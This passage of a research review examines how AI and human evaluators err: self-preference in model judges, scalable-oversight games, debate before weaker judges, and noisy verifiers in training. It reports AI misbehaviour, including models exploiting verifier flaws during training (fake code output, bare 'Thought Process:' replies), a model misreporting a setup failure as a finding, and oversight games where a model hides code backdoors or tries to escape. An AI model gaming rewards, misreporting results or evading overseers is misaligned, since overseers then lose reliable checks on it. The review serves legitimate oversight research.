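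For papers with publication records, Akella and colleagues also compared the scores with the papers' novelty. As in Teplitskiy's study, they measured novelty by unusual combinations of journals in the reference list. Human scores correlated with novelty at −0.10, and the models' scores at 0.04 to 0.10. The human result is in the same direction as the penalty that Boudreau and colleagues found for the most novel grant proposals.

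These correlations are tiny, since a correlation of 0.10 accounts for about 1% of the variation in scores. They also don't show that the models favored novelty specifically, because the models' scores rose slightly with conventionality too (0.05 to 0.15). Human scores fell with conventionality (−0.13), the opposite of what we would expect if people simply preferred familiar work. The papers compared were old enough to have several years of citations, so the models may have learned in training which ones had become well known.

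The text of the reviews suggests that models do not examine novelty closely. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites a study by Shin and colleagues in which model-written reviews concentrated on technical validity and covered novelty less than experts' reviews did. *NovBench* (2026), which tests how well models assess novelty, reports that two of the stronger models exaggerated papers' contributions. They drew nearly all their praise from the contributions claimed in each paper. When a paper was new in several ways, the models often missed some of them.

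A paper's own account of its contributions is poor evidence of novelty because its authors may not know that the same work has been done before, so a reviewer has to compare it with earlier research. *Beyond "Not Novel Enough"* (2025) describes a system that makes this comparison, using a procedure modelled on how experts assessed the novelty of 182 papers. Such a system should catch repetition better than a model that reads only the submission. But finding no earlier version of an idea doesn't show that the idea is worth pursuing.

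Models may also have trouble recognizing exceptional papers. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, selects a few accepted papers for talks and most of the others for posters. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) compares three models with human reviewers on 300 submissions to the 2026 conference. Human reviewers rated the papers chosen for talks higher than the posters, but none of the models did, and two rated the talks comparatively low. The models also used a narrower range of scores, which makes it harder for any paper to stand out. But the comparison favours the human reviewers, because their ratings helped decide which papers got talks. A paper can also earn a talk without being especially novel.

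On this evidence, models are too generous to papers in general, and neither reward nor penalize novelty much.

### Research ideas before and after testing

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) reports the experiment that Brown described. Reviewers became much less enthusiastic about model-written ideas after researchers had tested them. The experiment shows how human reviewers responded to unfamiliar ideas, not how language-model judges would.

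Si and colleagues randomly assigned each of 43 researchers one idea about language models. A system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 24 of the ideas, and human experts wrote the other 19. The researchers could adjust details of the experiments but not the central method. Each wrote a short paper, and 58 expert reviewers then scored the papers and code without knowing where the ideas came from. The table compares these scores with the scores earlier reviewers gave the written ideas, on a scale from 1 to 10.

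| | Model's ideas, before | Model's ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Excitement | 5.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

The model's ideas scored higher than the human ideas on every measure before testing and lower on every measure afterwards. The final ranking is uncertain because none of the differences after testing was statistically significant when each idea counted once. There is much stronger evidence that scores fell more for the model's ideas than for the human ideas, a difference that was significant on all four measures.

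The drop in novelty ratings is the most revealing, because a failed experiment makes an idea less exciting but not less new. The central method stayed the same, and reviewers judged the two groups of projects about equally faithful to the original ideas. At least one set of reviewers therefore probably misjudged how novel the model's ideas were. The first set seems more likely to have done so, since the second could see what each method involved. But a disappointing result may also have lowered the second set's opinion of the whole project.

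Scores before testing were also a poor guide to which individual ideas would do well. The correlation between the two sets of scores was weak for most measures and moderately negative for excitement about the model's ideas. Each idea had only a few reviews, so noise would weaken the correlation even if reviewers could partly predict success.

### Judges and their own mistakes

A model that checks its own work may be too lenient because it is biased toward its own style, or because it repeats the mistake it made when answering. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied this with questions about medical images, such as which side of the body shows an abnormality. Six small open-weight models answered questions from five datasets, then judged answers without seeing the answer key. When judging their own answers, they accepted 71.0% of the wrong ones.

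To separate self-preference from general leniency, the researchers had each model judge wrong answers from all six models without saying which model wrote them. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each producer's errors were, they found that the odds of a judge accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high if the answer was its own. For example, a judge that accepted 60% of other models' wrong answers would accept about 78% of its own at the low end of this range and about 93% at the high end.

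Jin and colleagues then had the models answer the questions again without seeing their earlier wrong answers. In 79.0% of cases, they gave the same wrong answer or a compatible one. This suggests that they accepted their own errors mostly because they were still making them. It also fits Zhou and colleagues' proposal that judges solve the problem and compare answers, since a judge that repeats its own mistake will get a matching answer.

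A narrower check helped somewhat. When a model's second answer differed from its first, the researchers turned the difference into a small question about the image, and the model answered it without seeing either earlier answer. This caught 23.9% of the wrong answers that the models had accepted, but it also overturned 12.1% of the right ones.

Newer or more capable models may not be less biased. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which greater capability did not reduce self-preference and sometimes made it worse.

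### Self-preference or unfamiliarity

These experiments are stronger evidence of self-preference than of difficulty judging unfamiliar work. To isolate the effect of unfamiliarity, researchers would need familiar and unfamiliar work of known and equal quality, from producers unrelated to the judge. The closest comparison comes from Jin and colleagues, who also found that five models accepted wrong answers 22 to 34 percentage points more often on medical images than on general ones. Medical images may be less familiar to the models, but the questions about them may also be harder, and judges make more errors on harder problems even in familiar subjects.

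Some apparent self-preference may be a preference for model-written work in general. *LLM-REVal* (2025) reports that reviewers built on various models all favoured model-written papers over human ones. People then compared the 15 pairs of papers on similar topics for which the models' scores differed most. They chose the human paper 56.7% of the time and the model's paper 33.3%. Typical pairs would probably show less disagreement between people and models than these extreme ones. Still, models from different companies can share preferences, in which case using another company's model as the judge won't remove the bias.

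Leniency can also look like self-preference. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's experiment, the most lenient judge was Gemini 3.7 Flash, and all the answers came from another Gemini model. The researchers suggest that the judge may have favoured answers from its own model family, but without answers from other models, they couldn't tell whether it would have been just as lenient towards those.

Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, tested models on its own work, much of which is open-ended. The first round, in October 2026, covered six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch graded the results against the standards it sets for employees. The best models met 65% of the requirements, and models generally did worse on open-ended tasks than on clearly defined ones (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried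 to automate Epoch*).

In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. An experienced researcher would probably have suspected the setup first. GPT-6 Astra misjudged a result that had no answer key. It was not favoring its own work over someone else's, since it wasn't comparing the two.

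None of the six models in the November round met Epoch's standard for employees either. Hong (2026) also reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that models preferred their own output to better human work. This could be self-preference, but the models may also have been poor judges of what makes such work good. In the October round, for example, Claude Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart even after seeing many examples of Epoch's graphics. A model that thinks a crowded chart is informative will both make crowded charts and prefer them to simpler ones.

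Epoch could separate the two explanations by asking each model to compare the human work with another model's output of the same quality as its own. If the model still preferred the worse work, a bias toward its own output could not fully explain the error. Repeating the comparison on familiar and unfamiliar tasks would show whether the model's judgment is worse on unfamiliar ones.

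## Evaluators weaker than the system they oversee

Epoch's staff could see that a model's chart was cluttered because they make better charts themselves. An evaluator who is less skilled than the producer lacks that advantage. This gap in skill may matter more than the complexity of the work, because complexity seems to cause errors mainly when the evaluator can't follow the work, as in the logic puzzles of Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues. Judges also miss more of a producer's mistakes when the producer is stronger.

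If evaluator error depends on the gap in ability between evaluator and producer, it could stay constant as the work gets more complex, provided evaluators improve as fast as producers. People improve more slowly than language models, so their errors would increase without help.

### Oversight as a game

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treated oversight as a game between an overseer and a model that tries to defeat it. They rated the players with Elo scores, the system that ranks chess players. If the overseer's rating is G and its opponent's is H, the overseer's chance of winning is:

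p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Equal players each win half the time. A player who is 200 points behind wins 24% of games, and one who is 400 points behind wins 9%.

Each model had a general rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers, and a separate rating for each role in each game. The researchers expected the game rating to be flat for models too weak to play the game at all, then to rise in a straight line with the general rating, and to become flat again once a model had nothing left to learn.

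They tested this on a game in which two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who opens with 1 and then always stops at 6, 11 and 16 cannot lose, however capable the opponent. The models' results roughly followed the three stages. Some real evaluations, such as checking a factorization by multiplication, also have an upper plateau.

The team then fitted lines to the results of four games that resemble oversight more closely.

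| Game | Overseer's task | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two opposing models is right | Helps the judge, not the debaters | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Five players find the secret killer among them | Helps both sides, overseers more | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault hidden in a program | Helps both sides, the attacker more | 10.0% |
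| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping | Helps the overseer, hardly the AI | 9.4% |

The last column contains estimates, not observed results. The models' general ratings spanned only 274 points, so a 400-point gap lies beyond the data. The estimates also assume that oversight can proceed in steps, with a trusted model checking a somewhat stronger one, which then checks the next. Every step must succeed, and each figure is for the number of steps that works best.

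Steps help when the rules favour the overseer, but not in an ordinary game, where two steps of 200 points would succeed only 6% of the time (0.24 × 0.24). For example, an overseer with a 400-point advantage over an opponent of equal general ability would have an even chance against an opponent 400 points more capable in a single step, and a 58% chance in two steps.

The debate figure is less encouraging than it looks, because a judge who guesses is right half the time. In the other three games, an overseer that acts at random almost never wins.

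### What the games leave out

These games differ from most evaluation because the researchers told every overseen model to defeat the overseer. Most producers try to do the work well, and the evaluator only has to judge the result, often with tools and extra time. A 9% success rate in these games therefore does not mean a much weaker evaluator would misjudge 91% of ordinary work.

Results in the Backdoor Code game reflect both the overseer's errors and the attacker's skill. To win, the attacker had to write a fault that passed the program's tests, produced a wrong output on a chosen input, and escaped the overseer's notice. More capable attackers won more often because more of their faults worked. Working faults written by stronger models were no more likely to escape notice. Even the strongest attackers did not clearly win more than half their games against the weakest overseers, so the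 10% estimate depends heavily on extending the fitted lines. The scoring also ignored false alarms, so an overseer that flagged every program would have won every game.

Engels and colleagues did not vary complexity separately, so they can't show that the gap in skill between evaluator and system matters more than complexity. More usefully, they found that the effect of the gap depends on the form of oversight, so changing how the evaluator receives the work, or who helps the evaluator, might reduce the disadvantage.

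### Debate before a weaker judge

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed that two equally capable models argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge. They hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than telling one convincingly. Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. Consultancy is a weak baseline, because a judge who always believes the consultant scores 50%.

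Early results on debate depended on what the judge could see. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not help people answer hard questions about a text. Later experiments hid the text from the judge but not from the debaters, and judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. Khan, Hughes and colleagues found in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate. In consultancy, stronger models made judges less accurate because the judges agreed with them more often. Debate had less of an advantage when judges could read the text, so some of its benefit came from debaters finding evidence rather than from better checking.

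*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to mathematics, coding and logic. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant was randomly assigned an answer to argue for. But when the debaters had no information hidden from the judge, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) gave the judge the whole problem and a stronger model's answer. In debate, the same model also acted as a critic, which could agree or disagree with the answer. In consultancy, there was no critic, and the model that wrote the answer defended it. The judge's score, out of 100, is the average of its performance on right answers and on wrong answers.

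| Task | Producer and critic (problems solved alone) | Judge (problems solved alone) | Change in judge's score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 |
| Visual logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 |
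| Visual logic | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 |

The second and third changes could easily be due to chance, and the first shrank to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In the three pairings that benefited, false acceptances fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points while false rejections stayed about the same. The critic therefore improved the judges' sensitivity and didn't just make them stricter.

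Debate helped even when the gap in skill was wide. Gemini 3 Flash benefited although it could solve only an eighth of the puzzles. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. Without a critic, gpt-oss-20B had checked the answer itself in 67% to 82% of the cases where it reached a correct verdict. With a critic, that fell to between 16% and 31%, as it tended to summarize the critic's opinion instead. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but it seems worth testing both conditions before relying on a critic. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds added no measurable improvement.

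Human judges also gained from debate in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known developments in science and technology, and about half the judges began with a false belief about the topic. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, but went from 51.3% to 48.8% after a conversation with a single adviser.

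The improvement from 41% to 57.6% is statistically significant, but judges who abandoned their beliefs and guessed would also have improved, to 50%. The percentages imply that 92 people judged debates, too few to show clearly that 57.6% is better than guessing. More confident judges were more accurate, though. In a larger sample that included people who later discussed the debate in groups, accuracy was 61.3% overall and 75.0% among those at least 85% confident.

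Debate had mixed effects on model judges with no assigned beliefs, apparently because some were too weak to use the arguments. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, but none of the three small open-weight models improved, and Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

### People who check with a model's help

A written critique is a simpler way than a debate to give an evaluator a list of possible faults. Elasky and colleagues cite experiments by William Saunders and colleagues in 2022 and Nat McAleese and colleagues in 2024, in which model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code. The models also reported problems that did not exist. Saunders's team found that larger models were better critics but also wrote answers that were harder to criticize. Whether critiques keep up with stronger models depends on which of these abilities grows faster.

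Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, found that people who questioned an unreliable chatbot did better than the chatbot alone or people alone. But when Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data in *Confirmation bias*, they found that on questions of factual knowledge, people who exchanged more than one message with the chatbot were less likely to answer correctly. Participants may have done well mainly by answering what they knew and trusting the chatbot on the rest. That strategy stops working once the chatbot can answer everything they can.

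Recchia and colleagues then gave 192 people two-option questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The model answered three of each person's four questions correctly (75%). People scored 55% alone and 71% after talking to the model. Half of them first read model-written arguments for both answers. This group was not significantly more accurate overall, but did better on the questions that the model got wrong. They also moved less towards the model's answers in general, with no clear sign that they had become better at recognizing when to distrust it, so the arguments may just have made them more skeptical of the model.

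For oversight, accuracy on the model's mistakes matters more than overall accuracy. Someone who always agreed with this model would score 75% and catch none of its mistakes. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, report results separately for questions a model got right and questions it got wrong. They selected questions on which GPT-5-mini had low confidence and showed people its two most likely answers, with explanations. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, close to the model's 37.7%. The gain was 17.4 points where the model was right. Where it was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points and not statistically significant.

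People also found these questions hard. Without help, individual answers were correct 44% of the time on the full set, and majority votes 50%. Help recovered some of the accuracy lost on hard questions, but the experiment did not test help on easier ones, so it can't show whether help makes error rise more slowly as questions get harder.

AI help can work better when it does not tell people what to conclude. In fact-checking experiments in *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people who saw only the evidence a model had gathered were right 79.3% of the time when the model's verdict was right, compared with 71.3% without help. When the model's verdict was wrong, they were right 64.0% of the time with the evidence and 61.5% without it. Other forms of help, such as showing the verdict, led people to rely on the model too much.

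*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) reports a larger effect among people deciding which law some online content broke. When the AI was wrong, the odds of a correct choice were about 11 times as high with "evaluative" help, which sets out evidence for and against the options, as with conventional explanations. That would raise a 20% chance of being right to about 73%. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 28.

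Experts can also miss errors in a model's evaluations. *EduPanel* (2026) describes a system of three AI agents that judge teaching videos. When researchers planted errors in its output, experts caught 44% of them and objected to 10% of the correct output. That corresponds to a d′ of about 1.1, close to that of the weaker evaluator in the table at the start. Experts revised only 21% of their own ratings where the AI was wrong, hardly more than the 17% where it was right. Legal reviewers did better in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), a study of rulings against defendants who do not respond to a lawsuit. They caught most of the AI's mistakes and gained more from its correct advice than they lost from its errors.

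### Proposing errors and confirming them

An evaluator who reads a long proof has to find a suspicious step and then decide whether it is wrong. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, give these jobs to separate calls of a language model. Their system, OSVerify, divides a solution into smaller and smaller pieces. A proposer, which can see the whole solution, examines each piece and lists possible errors. A validator then judges, one error at a time, whether each is imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the solution. The system repeats each check 16 times and rejects the solution if a large enough share of the checks confirm any one error.

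The team wanted to save experts' time without discarding the rare correct solutions, so they limited false rejections to 5% and measured how many wrong solutions still got through. They used two fairly weak models to imitate an evaluator facing work beyond its ability. In the comparison method, the same model judged the whole solution 16 times, and the team counted its votes for rejection.

| Wrong solutions accepted | Putnam competition | Hard2Verify olympiad problems | First Proof research problems |
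|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, voting | 62% | 31% | 64% |
| gpt-oss-120b, OSVerify | 30% | 15% | 42% |
| gpt-oss-120b, OSVerify with trained validator | 10% | 17% | 38% |
| gpt-5-mini, voting | 42% | 17% | 57% |
| gpt-5-mini, OSVerify | 17% | 14% | 40% |

Because the limit on false rejections was the same throughout, a stricter threshold can't explain the improvement. In a separate comparison on the First Proof problems, gpt-oss-120b was much better at judging a single proposed error than a whole solution. Its AUROC, the chance of ranking a random bad case below a random good one, was 0.90 for single errors and 0.68 for whole solutions. If scores for good and bad cases follow normal curves with equal spread, these correspond to d′ values of about 1.8 and 0.7. The tasks differ, however, and judging a proposed error is easier because someone has already pointed to the possible mistake.

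Even with the separation, error was higher on research problems than on competition problems. With voting, gpt-oss-120b accepted nearly the same share of wrong solutions on the Putnam competition problems and the First Proof research problems. OSVerify reduced both shares, but reduced the Putnam share more, so the gap grew from 2 points to 12. Difficulty may not explain the whole gap. The correct Putnam solutions were official ones and the wrong ones came from models, so differences in style could have made them easier to tell apart. The validator's training had also included other Putnam problems.

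The validator considers only errors that the proposer has raised, which limits what the system can catch. On Hard2Verify, OSVerify with gpt-oss-120b had already reached that limit, and training the validator brought no improvement. Dividing solutions into smaller pieces helped at first, but the gains soon levelled off.

Even so, filtering could save experts substantial work. If a tenth of the candidate solutions are right, an expert with no filter reads ten for each right one. At the First Proof rates for gpt-oss-120b, voting would reduce that to about seven and OSVerify to about five. These numbers are somewhat optimistic because the team chose the rejection threshold using the same solutions it used to measure the results.

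With stronger models, OSVerify found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints the team examined, and human experts confirmed the mistakes. The preprints' main conclusions still held after revision. The preprints came from OpenAI's October release, so Leech and colleagues' early count of repairs probably missed many errors. But 11 papers with major claims are not a random sample, and the team does not say how many false objections OSVerify raised.

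### When the helper misses the same errors

Adding a helper changes little if it overlooks the same errors as the evaluator, and its silence may even reassure the evaluator. Language-model judges make many of the same mistakes as one another, and Elasky and colleagues found that critics erred mostly by agreeing with wrong answers.

People and models share mistakes too. In Xu and colleagues' full test set, the model was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of questions. Sending those questions to people would have raised accuracy from 68.9% to about 78%, but the team had to choose questions by confidence, and accuracy reached only 69.3%. On questions about detecting deception, the model's confidence predicted its errors no better than chance.

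One reply is that helpers can be useful without being better at everything, as long as their strengths differ from the evaluator's. In the same study, people were better at noticing manipulation and familiar patterns of fraud, while the model was better at noticing technical threats. Carro and colleagues compared panels of seven model judges that discussed a debate before deciding. Discussion raised the accuracy of panels of different models from 58.3% to 64.3%. In panels of copies of one model, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, a drop that could be due to chance. The researchers had instructed the judges to hold true or false beliefs, so real panels may behave differently.

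A different procedure can also let a weaker model find an error that stronger models have missed. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes a number theory paper in which 12 rounds of review by Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found no error. A different procedure, OSVerify, then found one using the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Liu helped to develop OSVerify, and a single success does not show how often it misses errors that the other models catch.

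This reply is less convincing for errors that no available helper looks for. Evaluators' blind spots may also affect what producers learn. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found in 2024 that training a model on human approval can make people accept more of its wrong answers.

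## What rising evaluator error does to selection and training

People use evaluators' verdicts to choose among finished pieces of work and to train models. Both uses work less well on hard tasks, because producers get fewer answers right and evaluators often get worse at recognizing the right ones.

### The share of accepted work that is right

Let p be the base rate, t the share of good work that the evaluator accepts, and f the share of bad work that the evaluator accepts. A fraction tp of all the work is then good and accepted, and a fraction f(1 − p) is bad but accepted. Dividing the first fraction by the sum of the two gives the share of accepted work that is right:

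tp / (tp + f(1 − p))

| | p | t | f | Right answers accepted, per 1,000 candidates | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 570 | 40 | 93% |
| Hard task, same evaluator | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 95 | 90 | 51% |
| Hard task, worse evaluator | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 60 | 270 | 18% |

The drop from 93% to 51% occurs with no change in the evaluator's error rates. If the evaluator also gets worse, more than four in five accepted answers are wrong. The rates are invented, but the worse evaluator is plausible, since GPT-4o rejected an even larger share of the right answers to Zhou and colleagues' hardest problems.

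It is therefore not enough for an evaluator's error rates to stay level as tasks get harder. The odds that an accepted answer is right are p/(1 − p) multiplied by t/f. For 93% of accepted answers to be right on the hard task, t/f would have to rise from 9.5 to about 128. An evaluator that accepts 95% of right answers would then have to accept no more than about 0.7% of wrong ones.

### Why more candidates do not help

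A common way to attack a hard problem is to generate many candidate answers and submit one that the evaluator accepts. Iyengar derives the chance that this works. Suppose the system picks at random among the accepted answers and fails if there are none. If s = tp + f(1 − p) is the chance that the evaluator accepts any one candidate, then with N independent candidates from one producer:

chance of success = (tp / s) × [1 − (1 − s)^N]

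The bracket is the chance that the evaluator accepts at least one candidate, and it approaches 1 as N grows. The other factor is the share of accepted answers that are right. It doesn't depend on N, because extra candidates increase the accepted right answers and the accepted wrong ones in the same proportion.

With the worse evaluator on the hard task, the chance of success is 6% with one candidate and just under 18% with ten. With 50 candidates it is still 18%, although there is a 99.5% chance that at least one of the 50 is right.

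Real systems show a similar gap. With enough attempts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct produces at least one right answer for 98% of a set of competition problems, but its most common answer is right for only about 43% of them. Majority voting differs from the random choice in the formula, but both methods select a single answer.

The system could instead submit the answer with the highest score. Its accuracy is then limited by the share of right answers among those with the very highest scores, which may be larger or smaller than the share among all accepted answers. Iyengar found cases of both. With a score that combines several weak evaluators, choosing the highest-scoring answer solved 86% to 93% of MATH-500 problems, compared with about 81% for judges that only accept or reject. On GPQA, it solved about 43%, compared with 46% to 49% for a single call to a judge.

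### Choosing the top score

High scores can mislead, since an item may rank at the top because of a large error in its favour. This matters most when some items are harder to judge than others.

Suppose a funder scores 100 proposals, 90 familiar and 10 novel. True quality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. Evaluators are unbiased, but their errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 for familiar proposals and 2 for novel ones. On average, the highest score is about 2.8 among the familiar proposals and about 3.4 among the novel ones, even though there are nine times as many familiar proposals.

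As with the cautious referees, the best weight on a score is the share of the variance in scores that comes from quality, which is 0.8 for familiar proposals and 0.2 for novel ones. The best-scoring familiar proposal therefore has an expected quality of about 2.2, and the best-scoring novel one about 0.7. A novel proposal gets the top score about two-thirds of the time. A funder who always funds the top-scoring proposal gets an average quality of about 1.3, while one who ignores the novel proposals gets about 2.2.

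James Smith and Robert Winkler named this kind of disappointment the optimizer's curse in 2006. It occurs even when every estimate is unbiased and equally noisy, because the option with the highest estimate probably has an error in its favour. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) reports that when someone chooses among a few equally good options, the chosen one falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average. When the options' true values are 1 apart, the average shortfall is 0.54, which the original paper had reported as 0.22 because of a mistake in the simulation.

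If all the errors are equally large and the options come from the same population, the highest estimate is too high but still identifies the option with the highest expected value. If the errors differ in size, the ranking is also wrong. Raising the standard can then make the selection worse, as the next table shows for a large pool with the same mix of proposals and errors as the example.

| Lowest score accepted | Share of accepted proposals that are novel | Average true quality of accepted proposals |
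|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 1.16 |
| 2 | 36% | 1.49 |
| 3 | 73% | 1.31 |
| 4 | 96% | 1.08 |

Raising the standard removes weak proposals at first. Beyond a certain point, it mostly removes familiar proposals and leaves novel ones with lucky scores. *When More Selection is Worse*, by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, describes a similar paradox in a model where performance is skill plus noise. As selection continues, the average skill of the survivors can rise and then fall.

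A bias against novelty has the opposite effect. Suppose evaluators judged novel proposals as precisely as familiar ones but took a point off each. The highest-scoring novel proposal would score about 0.7 on average, although its expected quality would be about 1.4. Novel proposals would rarely win, and those that did would tend to be better than their scores. In the medical school's grant competition, the most novel proposals received lower scores, but their scores were no more scattered, so the funder had more reason to worry about bias than about novel proposals winning by luck.

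### Training on noisy verdicts

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several answers to each problem and an evaluator, usually called a verifier, marks each one 1 or 0. Training then makes answers with above-average marks more likely and the others less likely, so it reinforces any wrong answer that the verifier accepts.

Training can still succeed when most rewarded answers are wrong. On the hard task with the worse evaluator, 82% of rewarded answers are wrong, but training still favours right answers over many attempts because each has a 60% chance of a reward, compared with 30% for a wrong answer.

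Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that if errors are random, the model improves when t − f is positive, drifts when it is zero, and gets worse when it is negative. The base rate affects only the speed of learning, which is slowest on problems that the model almost always or almost never solves. In the example, t − f is 0.85 for the better evaluator and 0.30 for the worse one.

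They tested this by training a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on about 10,000 Python problems while randomly reversing some of the verdicts. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of a separate set of problems.

| t − f | Right programs accepted (t) | Wrong programs accepted (f) | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 90% | 20% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 0% | 16.0% |
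| 0.3 | 100% | 70% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 50% | 60% | 0.2% |

Rad and colleagues argue that noise slows learning but doesn't change the final result, as long as the difference is positive. Their training runs were too short to confirm this, since the noisy runs had not caught up by the end. The two rows with a difference of 0.3 suggest that false acceptances do more harm than false rejections. By their equations, this should hold while the model gets most answers wrong, and false rejections should do more harm once it gets most of them right. False acceptances would then matter most on hard problems, where judges that reason at length also make more of them.

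The survey by Gupta and Joshi includes cases where models improved greatly despite many wrong rewards. In one, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed 30%. In another study, reversing the verdicts on 10% of individual answers lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points. Random errors can also lower the final result if training has a fixed budget or includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

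Some of the tolerance may be specific to Qwen models, which 44 of the survey's 46 training studies used. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. The gains largely vanished on newer questions, and Llama models improved little or got worse. This may be because the Qwen model had already seen the test, since it could complete more than half of the MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each. A high score after noisy training is therefore weak evidence that the model learned anything from the noisy verdicts.

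### Errors that a model can exploit

Real evaluators make more mistakes on some kinds of answer than on others, and a model in training can learn to produce the kinds they misjudge more often.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) built such errors into a verifier for arithmetic problems. One version accepted any answer that contained the word "python". The model learned to write code with invented output, and its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct verifier, according to Gupta and Joshi's summary. When the word was "Certainly", the model mostly reasoned soundly and added the word, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3%.

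The verifier's initial error rate did not predict how much training suffered. In another version, the verifier accepted wrong answers close to the right one. By about the 50th training step, it was accepting nearly every wrong answer, and the model largely stopped improving. The researchers then had the verifier accept near misses on only one side of the right answer. It accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but training went worse, probably because the rewards now pushed the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

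Models in training also learn to exploit evaluator errors that nobody planted. Gupta and Joshi describe a model whose judge tended to accept answers that opened with a show of reasoning. Eventually, 94% of the model's outputs were just the words "Thought Process:". In a study of medical answers scored against lists of criteria, a weak judge was wrong about 39% of the criteria it newly credited early in training and 65% later. The error rate did not rise in this way with a strong judge. Testing the judge before training would have missed most of these errors.

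Not all systematic errors lead to collapse. Faulty tests for a set of short programming problems raised one model's reward by 8.4 points but hardly affected its accuracy on new problems. The errors did not spread over 800 training steps. The model apparently found no general way to exploit them.

Systematic false rejections are usually less damaging, because the model can avoid whatever triggers them. When Egashira and colleagues' verifier rejected every answer in English, a Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved as usual. This is less reassuring for novel work, because if an evaluator rejects unfamiliar methods, a model can earn rewards by giving them up, and its accuracy on known problems may not suffer. The experiment didn't test this, but Rad and colleagues' theory predicts some loss of variety even with a perfect verifier, because training favours whichever correct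 method the model used most often at the start.

### Measuring errors by difficulty

One response is to measure error separately on easy and hard tasks, because an average over both can lead to bad decisions. Iyengar forecast how much answers to GPQA would improve if a judge were called nine times instead of once. For 64 candidates, the forecast gain was 10.0 points using average error rates for all questions and 4.6 points using rates that varied by question. The actual gain was 4.8 points.

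Measuring how often an evaluator accepts right answers, to within a few percentage points, takes perhaps 200 answers known to be right. If only a tenth of the candidates are right, finding those 200 means grading about 2,000. That would take more than 5,000 hours at the pace of the mathematicians who graded olympiad solutions for Pandit and colleagues. For work that is new to its field, there may be nobody who can label it reliably.

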